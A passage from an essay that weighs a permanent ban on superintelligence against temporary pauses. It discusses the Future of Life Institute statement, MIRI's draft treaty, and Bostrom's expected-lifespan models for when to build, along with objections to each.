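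One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasts this "unequivocal call for a global ban" with the temporary pause that the institute requested in 2023. The ban would indeed have no end date, but people could later lift it once they had met the two conditions.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement with a similar aim. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track specialised AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. These restrictions would last until developers could continue without risking catastrophe. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have also proposed a treaty with no end date, though according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

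Bostrom (2026) argues the other side in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might be fatal, but who will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they would live for another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately increases average life expectancy if

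(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that everyone dies. The condition holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, x has to be below about 33 percent.

By the arithmetic behind the first figure, it would be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity today so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42. Almost everyone would reject that trade, so average life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

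Bostrom concludes that developers should often delay superintelligence for a while if safety research reduces the danger over time. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance today that superintelligence would kill everyone, and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that people have about a 1 in 40 chance of dying from something else during each year of waiting. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 20 percent, which takes almost nine years. This example simplifies Bostrom's calculation, but the delays in his own tables are also usually shorter than ten years.

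*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. In a note accompanying the online version, Bostrom stresses that an overall verdict must include other important factors. The most obvious is later generations. If humanity could otherwise last for a million years, delaying by a year loses only a millionth of its future. Then, with the same research progress, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 0.001 percent, which takes a little over a century. If the world also has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending in some other way, the best delay is about 37 years.

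All three answers are temporary bans. The disagreement about whose interests count greatly affects how long the ban should last, but it gives neither side a reason to make it irrevocable. A permanent ban is best only if the danger is extreme and research hardly reduces it. Nobody can be sure today that this will remain true for centuries.

But research might not reduce the danger by a tenth every year. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent and can study it. He therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using the system fully. The Future of Life Institute's conditions could be hard to meet for the same reason. Scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without experimenting on systems that the prohibition forbids.

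A supporter of the prohibition can reply that a pause would be hardest to keep at that moment, because the developers would have the strongest reasons to go ahead, rivals could steal the system, and the system might already be dangerous to study. Bostrom's plan relies on the leading developer being willing to stop just before it finishes. OpenAI showed that a company can stop for a while when it put off a training run in August, but that pause lasted only weeks.

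Bostrom also fears that a pause would never end. He worries that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever making it permanent. This has happened with whaling. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might be worth building should therefore say in advance what evidence would justify lifting the ban and who would judge it. The words "broad" and "strong" in the institute's statement don't specify either.

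Even a ban on superintelligence that ends on time causes an irreversible loss for people who die before it ends, and roughly 60 million people die each year. The OECD describes the same problem for global warming, where governments that delay action may avoid wasting money they could never recover but allow warming they cannot undo. Waiting still gives later people a choice that building superintelligence could remove.

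Governments may face an earlier deadline for imposing a ban than for lifting it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. By Moorhouse's reasoning, the two governments are most likely to agree while neither expects to win. They would then have to accept a ban before they know how dangerous superintelligence is, and learn enough during the ban to decide when to end it.
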